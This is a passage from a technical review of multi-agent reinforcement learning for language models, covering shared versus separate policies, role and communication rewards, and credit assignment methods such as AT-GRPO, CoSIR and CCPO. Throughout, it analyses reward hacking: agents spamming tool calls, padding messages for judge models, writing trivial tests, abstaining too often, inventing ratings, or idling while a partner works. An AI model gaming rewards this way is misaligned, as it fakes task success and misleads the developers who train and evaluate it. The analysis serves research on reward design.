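| Orch-Workers | 0.6B | 37.7 | 31.6 | 36.0 | +1.1 |
| Orch-Workers | 1.7B | 58.5 | 52.3 | 55.5 | −1.6 |
| Orch-Workers | 4B | 76.1 | 69.6 | 67.9 | −9.1 |

Separate policies reached a clearly higher peak score than a shared policy in seven of the nine comparisons. The other two were within two points, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a tie. But the lead often disappeared with further training, so which setup is better depends on whether developers keep the best checkpoint or the last one. Small differences mean little because each configuration had only one run, and the researchers selected each peak using the same problems on which they reported its score.

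On code, separate policies peaked higher than a shared policy in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Eval-Opt with the 4B model, where the shared policy peaked at 38.1% and the separate policies at 30.3%. That separate run stopped at step 160, before the shared run peaked at step 230, and the difference between them up to step 160 was within noise. When both settings had a similar number of training steps, separate policies had a clear lead only for Eval-Opt with the two smaller models.

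The copies of the single agent matched or beat the trained Voting and Orch-Workers teams on both tasks. Only Eval-Opt with separate policies beat the copies, on mathematics at every size and on code at the two smaller sizes. Eval-Opt agents read and respond to each other's work over several turns, whereas voters and workers never see each other's answers. Specialised training seems to help more when agents interact.

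### What the roles had learned

With separate 1.7B policies, the evaluator in Eval-Opt learned to detect unfinished answers but rarely caught mistakes in finished ones. Near the end of training, it rejected 683 of the 756 wrong first attempts that had run into the length limit, but only two of the 99 wrong attempts that were complete. The generator had adapted to this by completing its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and otherwise using the next turn to continue.

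Zeng and colleagues then replaced the trained evaluator with a fixed one-line rule that triggers another attempt whenever the last one hit the length limit. With the 1.7B model, the team scored 60.4% using the rule and 57.6% using the trained evaluator. With the 4B model, it scored 74.9% and 75.2%. Both differences were within noise, so the rule could replace the trained evaluator at these sizes.

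With the 0.6B model, the same change lowered the score from 39.5% to 34.3%. The evaluator was harder to replace here because it was doing some of the generator's work. In a separate evaluation of the same checkpoint, the team corrected 408 wrong first attempts, and in 344 of these cases the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

The generator's training mattered most at 1.7B. Under the fixed retry rule, the trained generator scored 60.4%, while the single agent scored 55.9% with the same retries. At the other two sizes, the difference was within noise.

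In Voting, the aggregator learned to do little more than count votes. With the 1.7B model and separate policies, the team's accuracy was within half a point of that of a simple vote count. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the aggregator chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases.

### Why shared policies learned slowly and separate ones declined

Part of the difference between the settings came from how the training software weighted the outputs. In the shared Voting team at 1.7B, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' outputs averaged 2,241. Training averaged the loss over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as each voter token.

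The aggregator writes one of the four outputs in a run, so an equal share of the update would be 25%, but its measured share was between 76% and 90%. Most of the shared policy's learning signal therefore came from choosing among answers rather than solving the problems.

When Zeng and colleagues weighted each role's loss by its average output length, the shared policy reached 90% of the expected gain after 136 steps instead of 281. The difference between its peak and the separate policies' peak was within noise. Slow learning in a shared policy can therefore come from the loss formula, even when the roles do not conflict.

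With separate policies, mathematics scores in Voting and Orch-Workers fell after their peak at both 1.7B and 4B. For example, the 1.7B Voting team dropped from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the 4B team dropped from 68.1% to 54.9%. The decline came from the voters and workers, whose outputs became less predictable and hit the length limit more often. The aggregator, orchestrator and synthesizer showed no such steady change. This decline differs from role drift, in which an agent stops doing its part while the team's score holds. The 1.7B Eval-Opt team also declined late in training, although it has no voters or workers.

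The difference in how often training updated each adapter's weights probably contributed. The software made one update per 512 outputs. Each training step covered 64 problems with eight runs each, so the aggregator wrote 512 outputs and its adapter received one update. The three voters wrote 1,536 outputs in total, so their shared adapter received three.

Zeng and colleagues merged the voters' three changes into one and trained for longer. The score peaked at 60.9% at step 470, ten points above the original run, and had not declined significantly by step 500. Separate policies had led the shared one by 4.4 points in this workflow, so a setting that few papers discuss mattered more here than the choice between shared and separate weights.

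The decline can also happen without a team. A single generator trained without an aggregator, on rewards for its own answers, got worse when its adapter changed three times per step. The shared policy with the corrected weighting also got worse, falling by 14.5 points after its peak. The original shared policy may have been stable partly because its voters were learning little.

### A searcher and a generator

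*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, June 2026) found that separate adapters for question answering performed worse than a shared one at first, but later performed better. Park, Cho and Lee trained a searcher, which looks for documents on Wikipedia, and a generator, which answers from those documents. During training, the generator could also abstain if the documents seemed insufficient.

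The rewards use three yes-or-no values. Let s be 1 if the documents are sufficient, v be 1 if the generator abstains, and a be 1 if its answer is correct. The searcher's and generator's rewards are then

r(searcher) = s(1 − v)

r(generator) = s·a + (1 − s)·v

If the searcher finds the right documents but the generator answers wrongly, the searcher receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. If the documents are insufficient and the generator abstains, the searcher receives 0 and the generator receives 1. In these cases, neither agent loses reward for the other's mistake. But the searcher does lose its reward if the generator abstains despite good documents, which encourages the searcher to find evidence that the current generator can use.

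The generator can exploit this scheme by abstaining too often, since abstaining is easier than answering a hard question. To train the generator to answer despite distractions, Park and colleagues added three distracting documents to sets that already contained the answer. Without this addition, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

The policy comparison used one LoRA adapter of rank 64 for the shared setting and two of rank 32 for the separate setting. Rank is the inner dimension of an adapter's small matrices, so both settings trained the same total number of weights. The shared policy was slightly ahead early in training. By the end, the separate adapters averaged 46.6% across seven benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, against 45.2% for the shared one, and 39.8% against 38.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. They scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks with each model.

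Park and colleagues suggest that sharing a model initially helps the roles learn from each other, but that their different objectives later interfere. The first part of this explanation is doubtful because the learning rates, which set the size of each update, also differed. With Qwen3-8B, the separate searcher's learning rate was one fifth of the shared policy's. With Qwen2.5-7B, both separate adapters had one tenth of the shared rate. One would expect the separate policies to start more slowly at these lower rates. When Zeng and colleagues used the same learning rate for shared and separate policies, the separate policies usually learned faster.

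The number of weights trained may also matter more than how the team divides them. When Park and colleagues trained all the weights of one shared model, it averaged 47.2% with Qwen3-8B and 42.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, better than the separate adapters in both cases. They did not train all the weights of two separate models, so doing that might improve separate policies too.

They also ran a milder version of the exchange test, pairing searchers and generators from different points in training. Each agent kept its own prompt and format, so an unfamiliar role could not explain a failure. Given the same documents, later generators answered more accurately. When every searcher had found the answer to a question, the later searchers' documents were at least as useful as the earlier searchers'. The agents had therefore learned skills that worked with several versions of their partner, rather than conventions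 specific to one version.

### Roles without a designer

In all these teams, a designer chose the roles. ExRole instead derives roles from a team's past rollouts. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* assigns no roles. Its method, PA-MAGRPO, gives each agent a private adapter and trains all the adapters with MAGRPO on the same team reward.

One of its test games, Cleanup, has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, but cleaning earns nothing directly, so a successful team needs some agents to clean while others eat. The agents choose actions from a list, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and a program carries out the movements. In Overcooked, two agents cook and deliver soup. In Commons Harvest, seven agents must avoid stripping the apple patches bare, so all of them need the same restraint.

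The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B over 20 test episodes, with the same action menu in every column.

| Game | Untrained model | One shared adapter | Private adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples eaten) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 93.25 |
| Overcooked (soups delivered) | 0.20 | 2.25 | 6.80 |
| Commons Harvest (apples eaten) | 76.63 | 90.44 | 95.68 |

When each agent has its own adapter, chance differences in behaviour can grow into roles. Suppose that in one good run of Cleanup, agent 2 happens to clean while agent 5 eats. Both receive the same positive advantage, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's choices. Agent 2 becomes more likely to clean and agent 5 more likely to eat, and later runs reinforce the difference. A shared adapter receives both updates at once. In Cleanup, it sometimes reached about 55 apples in a single training round but soon lost the ability to do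 so. In Commons Harvest, where the agents don't need to differ, the gap between shared and private adapters was small compared with the variation between episodes.

The comparison with a shared adapter comes from one training seed. Five further runs with private adapters averaged 92.85 apples in Cleanup, so the private-adapter result is reliable, but another run with a shared adapter might do better than 0.10.

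The size of the gap in Cleanup also depends on the prompts. All seven agents get the same instructions, and their prompts differ mainly in each agent's number, position and view of the map, so a shared model has little basis for dividing the work. On Plan-Path, where the prompts told the agents which role to play, one shared policy reached 96%. Separate weights therefore seem most valuable when the agents need to behave differently and their prompts do not tell them how. Even then, separate weights do not ensure that agents divide the work. In the Overcooked kitchen, where either cook can make soup alone, one agent learned to do the whole job while its partner stood idle.

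## What the agents are rewarded for

The idle cook in Overcooked received the same reward as its partner because both were scored on the soups the team delivered. Developers who want more control over what each agent learns can also reward it for its own work, intermediate steps, tool calls or messages. The table shows how these rewards apply to the calendar team.

| Signal | Who or what computes it | What it teaches | How one agent can exploit it |
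|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward: one score for the final result, given to every agent | a program that runs hidden tests on the finished function, or a judge where no program can | anything that helps the final result | contribute little and still collect the score |
| Role reward: a score for how well one agent did its own part | a test or rubric written for that role | the skills of the role | meet the role's test in the easiest way |
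| Process reward: a score for an intermediate step | a trained model or a fixed rule | good steps, before any final result exists | add steps that look good to the scorer |
| Tool-use reward: a score for an agent's tool calls | a program that checks whether the calls ran, or compares them with a list of expected calls | choosing tools and filling in their arguments | make redundant calls |
| Communication reward: a score for a message | a trained verifier, a judge model, or a calculation of what the listeners learn | sharing, asking and correcting | pad or repeat messages |

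Zhang sorts the rewards in this literature into eight families. The table covers six of them and puts rewards for individual agents and rewards for roles in one row. The other two are weighted mixtures of several signals and rewards for an orchestrator's decisions to delegate.

Most methods combine several reward terms. In every mixture Zhang reviewed, researchers set the weights by hand, and no method adjusted them automatically during training. Each added term gives the agents more feedback, but also another way to earn reward without doing the task. Zhang suspects that this is why papers tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines when their methods use many reward terms, but no study has compared the methods directly.

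Designing a reward for a role also requires knowing what good work in that role looks like. *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) deals with tasks where nobody knows this. Its method starts from random roles and encourages the models to behave differently from one another while keeping the team consistent. Differences in behaviour are easier to measure than how well an agent performs its role, but they may not help the team.

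### Redundant tool calls and padded messages

Suppose an agent is rewarded for recall, the share of the required tool calls that it made. If a question requires three calls, an agent that makes those three and 15 useless ones still gets the full reward. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on chemistry questions that needed 3.15 calls on average. They report that different reward designs caused failures including tool spamming and runs that never reached an answer.

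Some of their rewards therefore replace recall R with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the agent's calls that the question required. In the example, precision is 3/18, so the F1 score is only 0.29. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) keeps a recall reward but subtracts a penalty for calls beyond a budget. In its example setting, an agent can make six calls on a task that needs four before the penalty starts, which leaves room for a retry.

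Partial credit creates another loophole. *MATCH* (2026) points out that if a reward adds separate points for the tool's name and its arguments, an agent can earn some by attaching the right arguments to the wrong tool. MATCH gives credit for arguments only when they are part of a call to the right tool.

Zhang reports that the methods MATPO and Agent Lightning counter tool spam by making the tool reward depend on the task's outcome. This helps, but it does not make every call useful. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a model that could crop and enlarge parts of an image earned a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that used this tool. With Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased tool use both on problems the model failed without the tool and on problems it could already solve. Helpful and harmful calls both increased.

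An agent can also earn high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers without basing its reasoning on what the tools returned. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. Some rewards are meant to prevent it by checking whether an answer is based on the retrieved evidence.

Agents can pad their messages in a similar way. According to Zhang, when a judge model scores messages, agents learn to make them longer to earn partial credit. The calendar team's tester might need only one line to report that the function fails when one booking ends as the next begins. If the judge scores thorough reports higher, the tester could learn to restate the request and list every test that passed, which would make the useful line harder for the coder to find.

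### A coder and a tester under AT-GRPO

AT-GRPO combines a team reward with a role reward:

rᵢ = α × r(team) + r(role)ᵢ

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 without tuning it. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of prepared unit tests that the program passes. The coder's role reward is the pass rate of its own code. The tester's role reward is the share of its tests that a known-correct reference solution passes.

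In this example with invented numbers, the coder's program passes six of ten prepared tests. It fails whenever one booking ends as the next begins. The tester might write five trivial tests, such as checking an empty calendar or one with a single booking. It could instead write five demanding tests that expose the bug, but with a wrong expected result in one of them.

| Output | Team reward | Role reward | Total |
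|---|---|---|---|
| The coder's program | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Five trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Five demanding tests, one of them wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The trivial tests score higher, although the coder learns nothing from them. The reward depends only on whether the tests are valid, and easy tests are the most likely to be valid.

The team reward does not correct this, because neither agent's training depends on α in this formula. AT-GRPO compares tester outputs written for the same program, so they all receive the same team reward, here 0.6, and subtracting the group's average removes it. If the two tester outputs formed a group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 whatever the value of α. For the coder, the team and role rewards are both the pass rate of its code, so a larger α only scales the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

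In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe a fuller tester reward that includes a mutation score, the share of small, deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch. This part of the reward reaches its maximum when the tests catch 60% of the bugs, so trivial tests would score poorly on it. However, the weights listed for the tester are inconsistent, so it is unclear how much the mutation score counted.

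The role rewards for puzzles were also detailed. On Plan-Path, 80% of the planner's role reward depended on choosing a move on a shortest route. To see how much this detail mattered, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B again with a team reward only for solving the puzzle and a role reward only for correct formatting. The score fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku, so detailed role rewards explain little of AT-GRPO's success on puzzles. The experiment did not include code, where the tester's reward has a loophole.

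### Rewarding a checker for rejecting altered answers

*UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) trains three policies separately. A task-setter writes mathematics problems, a solver answers each one eight times with the help of Python, and a checker writes four short programs that accept or reject a solution. A checker that approves everything is as useless as a tester that writes only trivial tests, so the paper also gives the checker answers that it should reject.

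A fixed procedure then makes five altered copies of each solution. In one example, it changes 2220 to 2200. Training runs every checking program on the originals and on the altered copies, and computes the checker's reward as

r = 0.4 × (share of originals accepted) + 0.5 × (share of altered copies rejected) − 0.1 × (similarity to another checking program)

Without the similarity penalty, a program that accepts everything earns 0.4, one that rejects everything earns 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly earns 0.9. The penalty discourages the checker from writing the same program four times.

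The solver's reward is the share of working checking programs that accept its solution. The task-setter earns reward for problems on which the solver's answers disagree and for which the checker can write discriminating programs, and loses reward for repeating itself. Training updates one policy at a time while the other two stay fixed.

The main weakness is that the originals are the solver's own attempts, which nobody has verified. If six of the eight attempts are wrong, a checking program that rejects every altered copy earns 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.6 for accepting only the two correct attempts, but 0.9 for accepting all eight. It could earn the 0.9 by checking whether the final answer matches the output of the solver's own code, since an alteration often breaks that match but a mistake carried through both the code and the answer does not.

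For the same reason, the checker's reported accuracy of 84.2% measures how well it tells originals from altered copies, not right answers from wrong ones.

Training the checker still helped the solver. The table gives the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B-Base and three random seeds.

| | Checker not trained | Checker trained |
|---|---|---|
| Task-setter not trained | 50.6 | 53.7 |
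| Task-setter trained | 52.9 | 56.4 |

Training the checker added about three points in each row. Some of this gain could come from extra computation, because training all three policies took 432 GPU-hours, compared with 312 for the solver alone.

Without the altered copies, the full team's average fell from 56.4 to 51.6, below the 52.9 reached with an untrained checker. Removing the copies also removes part of the task-setter's reward, which may account for some of the drop. But the result suggests that training a checker only to accept the solver's work can be worse than not training it.

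### Rewards for discussion

A message in a debate may contain a wrong answer and still lead the team to the right one. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, designed their reward with this in mind. Several agents first answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several turns. A trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward for one answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with its average score for everything the team writes in later turns:

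r = [V(own answer) + γ × V̄(next turn) + γ² × V̄(turn after that) + …] / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

V is the verifier's score, V̄ is its average over all agents in a turn, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later turns count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent's answer scores 0.2 with one turn left. If the three agents' answers in the last turn score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, the earlier answer earns (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. It earns the same even if the other agents improved without using it, because the reward does not estimate how later answers would have scored without it.

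Park, Han and colleagues add incentives for corrective and persuasive discussion, with bonuses for successful interactions and penalties for failed ones. They justify these with a simple game. In each turn, an agent can collaborate, for example by offering an unfinished idea, or work alone. Working alone has a higher immediate reward, R(alone), than collaborating, R(collab), but enough collaboration earns a larger reward, R(joint). With two turns, and a partner that collaborates with a fixed probability π, collaborating is the better choice if

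(R(joint) − R(alone)) × π ≥ R(alone) − R(collab)

Suppose the three rewards are 1 for joint success, 0.6 for working alone and 0.3 for collaborating. Collaborating is then worthwhile only if π, the probability that the partner collaborates, is at least 0.75. With a partner that collaborates 60% of the time, the agent learns to work alone. A bonus that raises the joint reward to 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.375, which makes collaborating with that partner the better choice.

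The result changes when both agents learn. Park, Han and colleagues show that the agents then settle on collaboration if the joint reward exceeds the larger of 3R(collab) − 2R(alone) and 2R(alone) − R(collab). With the same numbers, this threshold is 0.9, so even the original reward of 1 is enough. The game therefore supports training the agents together as well as adding a bonus, although it reduces a discussion to a choice between two actions.

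Because the verifier is a trained network, agents can learn to write what it rates highly, whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek avoided learned graders because of this risk. Still, in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 65.0% of a set of school mathematics problems alone and 81.0% after MAPoRL training. An untrained team in which one agent reasoned and another used Python solved 84.4%, so on this test changing the workflow helped more than training with discussion rewards.

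### A solver and an inspector with a coupled reward

In *MRC-MMAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reward an inspector according to what happens after its decision. Their agent answers questions about images and can search the web or zoom in. A single policy plays two roles, solver and inspector. The solver collects evidence and proposes an answer. The inspector, which does not see the correct answer, accepts the proposal or sends it back for one more attempt.

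A complete run receives 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for valid formatting, and up to 0.2 for the correction term, which depends on both roles. Every output in the run receives the advantage computed from this total. The table lists the possible outcomes of a run with valid formatting.

| First answer | Inspector | Final answer | Correction term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | right | 1 | 1.0 |
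| right | sends back | right | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | sends back | wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| wrong | sends back | right | 1 | 1.0 |
| wrong | sends back | wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| wrong | accepts | wrong | 0 | 0.1 |

An inspector that sends every answer back loses 0.2 each time the first answer was already right, while one that accepts every answer misses the chance to have wrong answers corrected. The solver gets the same total reward for a correct first answer as for a mistake that it later repairs, so it has little to gain from making mistakes on purpose.

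This reward matters because the untrained inspector sent back 98.3% of answers, which training reduced to 60.4%. Removing the correction term lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 62.3% on FVQA-Test, a set of visual questions that require searching, and from 62.0% to 60.2% on a second search benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also tested which roles need training, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Roles trained | First answer right | Final accuracy |
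|---|---|---|
| solver and inspector | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| solver only | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| inspector only | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| neither | 18.4% | 51.1% |

They conclude that the gain comes from coordinated improvement of the roles, but the final accuracies suggest that training each role helped independently. Training the solver added 11.1 points whether or not the inspector was trained, and training the inspector added 1.8 points whether or not the solver was trained. If the two roles had learned to work together, training both should have added more than the sum of the separate gains. The roles also share weights, so training one can change the other. The accuracy of first answers rose from 18.4% to 41.1% when training updated the model only on the inspector's outputs.

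Wang and colleagues report that joint training cut the inspector's wrong decisions from 10.4% to 5.3%, but this result is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. If 57.2% of first answers were right and the inspector sent back 60.4% of answers, at least 17.6% of all answers were right but were still sent back.

### Measuring a message in bits

In all these methods, the reward for a message depends on a learned verifier's output or on the final outcome. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much information a message gives its listeners. The paper uses its method, CoSIR, to train agents on an artificial task where this calculation is exact, then tests whether they also collaborate better on other tasks.

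A team of two to four agents must choose the best of four options. A table rates each option on five attributes, such as safety, as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1), and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table. In nearly half of the tasks, the ratings that everyone sees favour a wrong option, so the agents have to pool what they know privately. They write ordinary sentences, and a fixed language model and a set of rules extract the ratings they state and request.

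An evaluator program then works out what each agent could conclude. It considers every complete table that has a single best option and fits the ratings the agent has seen or heard. Treating these tables as equally likely, it counts the share in which each option wins. Surprisal measures how unexpected the correct option y* is, given an agent's information K. Team surprisal adds this up over all agents:

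Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

Suppose only agent 1 knows that option A is good on safety, and it tells agents 2 and 3. The probability each listener assigns to the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so each listener's surprisal falls from −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits to −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. The information value of the message is the total fall in team surprisal, which is 2 bits.

CoSIR calculates the training reward by multiplying this value by 0.7, because listeners in the task normally miss 30% of messages, and subtracting a reading penalty of 0.01. The reward for the message is therefore 1.39. Repeating a rating that all the listeners already know brings a reward of −0.01, which discourages one kind of padding. Sentences that state no rating aren't penalised this way, so the reward does little to discourage ordinary chatter.

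### Invented facts, questions and private answers

With only this reward, an agent could gain credit by inventing a rating that happened to point listeners towards the correct option. CoSIR therefore gives positive credit only if the rating is true and the speaker saw it in its own briefing or received it from a teammate, so a lucky guess gets no credit. If an invented rating misleads listeners, CoSIR deducts the full damage it does, plus 0.04 for fabrication. For example, if the rating lowered the probability that each of two listeners gave the correct option from 1/2 to 1/4, the total deduction would be 1.45.

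An agent loses only the reading penalty when it reports a true rating that temporarily misleads the team, or when it faithfully passes on a teammate's false report. A true rating can mislead when, for example, the best option has one poor rating and the listeners have not yet heard about its strengths.

A question contains no new information, so CoSIR scores it by the value of a truthful reply. Asking agent 1 about option A's safety, for example, has a potential value of two bits, the maximum for a question. The value falls if the asker has already heard a rating for that entry or the teammate may not get another turn. The asker earns its reward as soon as it asks, even if no answer comes. An agent loses 0.10 for each turn on which it leaves an answerable question open.

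Each agent also gives private answers, which show whether it used what it heard. It earns the probability, given its own information, that its chosen option is best, plus the share of the four options whose known ratings it added up correctly. An agent that chooses an option with a 0.5 probability of being best and gets three totals right earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. CoSIR does not compare the choice with the true best option, so an agent does not lose reward for a reasonable choice based on incomplete evidence.

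CoSIR uses one shared policy to play every agent. At each turn, the policy writes 16 candidate messages from the same prompt, and all of them are scored for training. CoSIR continues the discussion from a randomly chosen candidate, whereas AT-GRPO continues from the best one. CoSIR also rewards each part of a message separately, so a useful rating and a pointless question in the same message receive different rewards.

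### Transfer to seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B on rating tables and tested them on seven tasks they had not been trained on. As a control, they trained the same models in the same environment, rewarding only the team's final outcome. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
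|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (decisions from private facts) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH (calculations on divided data) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA (questions that need two agents' documents) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat (mathematics with a tool-running partner) | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm (answers under pressure from peers) | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles (joint logic puzzles) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
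| Collaboration Tax (coordination with divided information or duties) | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |

CoSIR improved all seven scores for all three models. The average gain per task was about 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 for Gemma. Outcome-only training gained 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 points for the same models, in that order. Several individual differences, including the one on SplitQA, are smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistency across tasks and models is stronger evidence than any single score. The models stayed within a point of their original scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

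Outcome-only training gave each discussion a single reward, while CoSIR compared messages written from the same prompt and credited individual statements. The two methods differ both in what they reward and in how precisely they assign the reward, so the control does not show that information rewards alone made the difference. More precise assignment may also explain why outcome rewards did so well in Zhao and colleagues' puzzles, where AT-GRPO compared outputs from identical prompts at every turn.

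As intended, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed more of their private facts on HiddenBench after training, 74.3% compared with 68.5% before. In one task, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies, and each agent knew one fact that the others lacked. Before training, two agents never mentioned theirs, and the team unanimously chose a building that had lost half its roof. After training, both agents shared their facts in the first round, and all four agents chose the right site.

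Chen and colleagues also used a language model to check discussions from three of the tasks for known types of team failure. Across the three models, agents ignored a teammate's input in 26.3% of discussions before training and 22.8% after. Repeated steps, which the reading cost was partly meant to discourage, appeared in 85.1% of discussions before training and 85.6% after.

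## Working out how much each agent contributed

CoSIR attaches each reward to the statement that earned it, but in most tasks the only reward is a score for the team's final result. An agent's credit is the part of that reward attributed to it during training. Under a shared team reward, every agent is credited with the full score.

Suppose the calendar team has only a planner and a coder, and the coder writes a correct function 60% of the time without a plan. The planner writes three kinds of plan.

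| Plan | Success rate with this plan | Planner's reward when the team succeeds | Difference the plan makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| explains how to treat bookings that touch | 90% | 1 | +0.3 |
| repeats the request | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| leaves out the sorting step | 30% | 1 | −0.3 |

The third plan harms the team, but three times in ten the coder sorts the bookings anyway, the team succeeds, and the update makes that plan more probable. The second plan contributes nothing but receives the same reward in every successful run.

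Over many runs these errors cancel out. The harmful plan fails seven times in ten, and each failure makes it less probable. If the planner writes the three plans equally often, the average reward is 0.6, and subtracting that average gives each plan an expected advantage equal to its value in the last column. A shared reward therefore moves the planner in the right direction on average, but individual updates are noisy. More precise credit assignment is worthwhile if it takes less compute than the runs it saves.

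### Removing an agent or replacing its message

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result it would have had otherwise. One version removes the agent:

credit(i) = R(team) − R(team without agent i)

Another version keeps the agent but replaces its message with others it could have written. The credit is the expected result after the actual message minus the average over all the messages the agent might have written, including that one. If the planner writes only the second and third kinds of plan, equally often, removal gives them credits of 0 and −0.3, while replacement gives them +0.15 and −0.15.

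*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at any given point in a run, the two versions differ by the same amount for every alternative. This difference cancels out when training compares an agent's outputs with one another, but it matters when developers compare agents or want to know whether the planner is worth running. Removing the planner also leaves a gap in the coder's prompt where the plan should be, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar input.

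### The Shapley value

Suppose agent A alone succeeds 40% of the time, agent B alone 20%, and both together 80%. Removing A lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, and removing B lowers it by 40. If each agent is credited with the drop its removal causes, the credits add up to 100 points, although the team's success rate is only 80%, because the benefit of working together is counted twice. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by adding the agents one at a time and averaging the improvement each one brings over every possible order.

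| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For n agents the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of agents that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is its success rate.

Ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, so estimating each group's success rate from 16 runs would take 16,384 complete runs for a single task. Each run requires generating new text, often thousands of tokens, because removing an agent changes what the others read. Some groups also make no sense, such as a team without the agent that writes the answer.

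Training does not need all this information. The values 0.5 and 0.3 divide the success between A and B, but the update depends on which of A's outputs were better than its others. Comparisons that take less compute can therefore be enough.

### CCPO: a solver with and without its thinker

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply removal to a team of two. A thinker writes out some reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, works as follows for each problem:

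1. Run the pair four times and score each final answer.
2. Let the solver answer the same problem four times without the thinker's text.
3. Pair each joint run with a solo run and take the difference, Δ = R(joint) − R(solo), as the thinker's raw credit.
4. Rescale Δ, squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1, and compare it with the other credits for that problem to get the thinker's advantage.
5. Reward the solver with g × (joint score) + (1 − g) × (solo score), using rescaled scores. The weight g, between 0 and 1, is larger if the thinker has helped in the past.

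The solver has no removal credit of its own, because removing it leaves no answer to score. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with GRPO.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO team with the thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (base) | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

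With the Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, the CCPO solver alone did slightly better than the whole team trained on a shared reward. Across all five benchmarks, CCPO scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. The largest differences were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. CCPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score there from 20% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.5% to 45%. With GSPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, CCPO was better in four comparisons, worse in three and equal in three. Each number comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation to generate the solo answers.

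Step 3 may explain why the gains are small. Suppose all four joint runs succeed, while the solo runs succeed, fail, succeed and fail. The thinker's raw credits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so its advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. But the solver never saw the thinker's text in the solo runs, so these differences are due only to chance. A shared reward would have given four advantages of zero. Subtracting the average solo result instead would remove the noise, but it would lower every run's credit by the same amount, so the thinker's advantages would be the same as under the shared reward.

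Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction does not bias the update and can make it less noisy. But they compare it with using the raw team reward, and GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Compared with GRPO, CCPO adds noise and no new information for the thinker, so any real gain probably comes from how it rewards the solver.

### Branching from a message: MALT and C3

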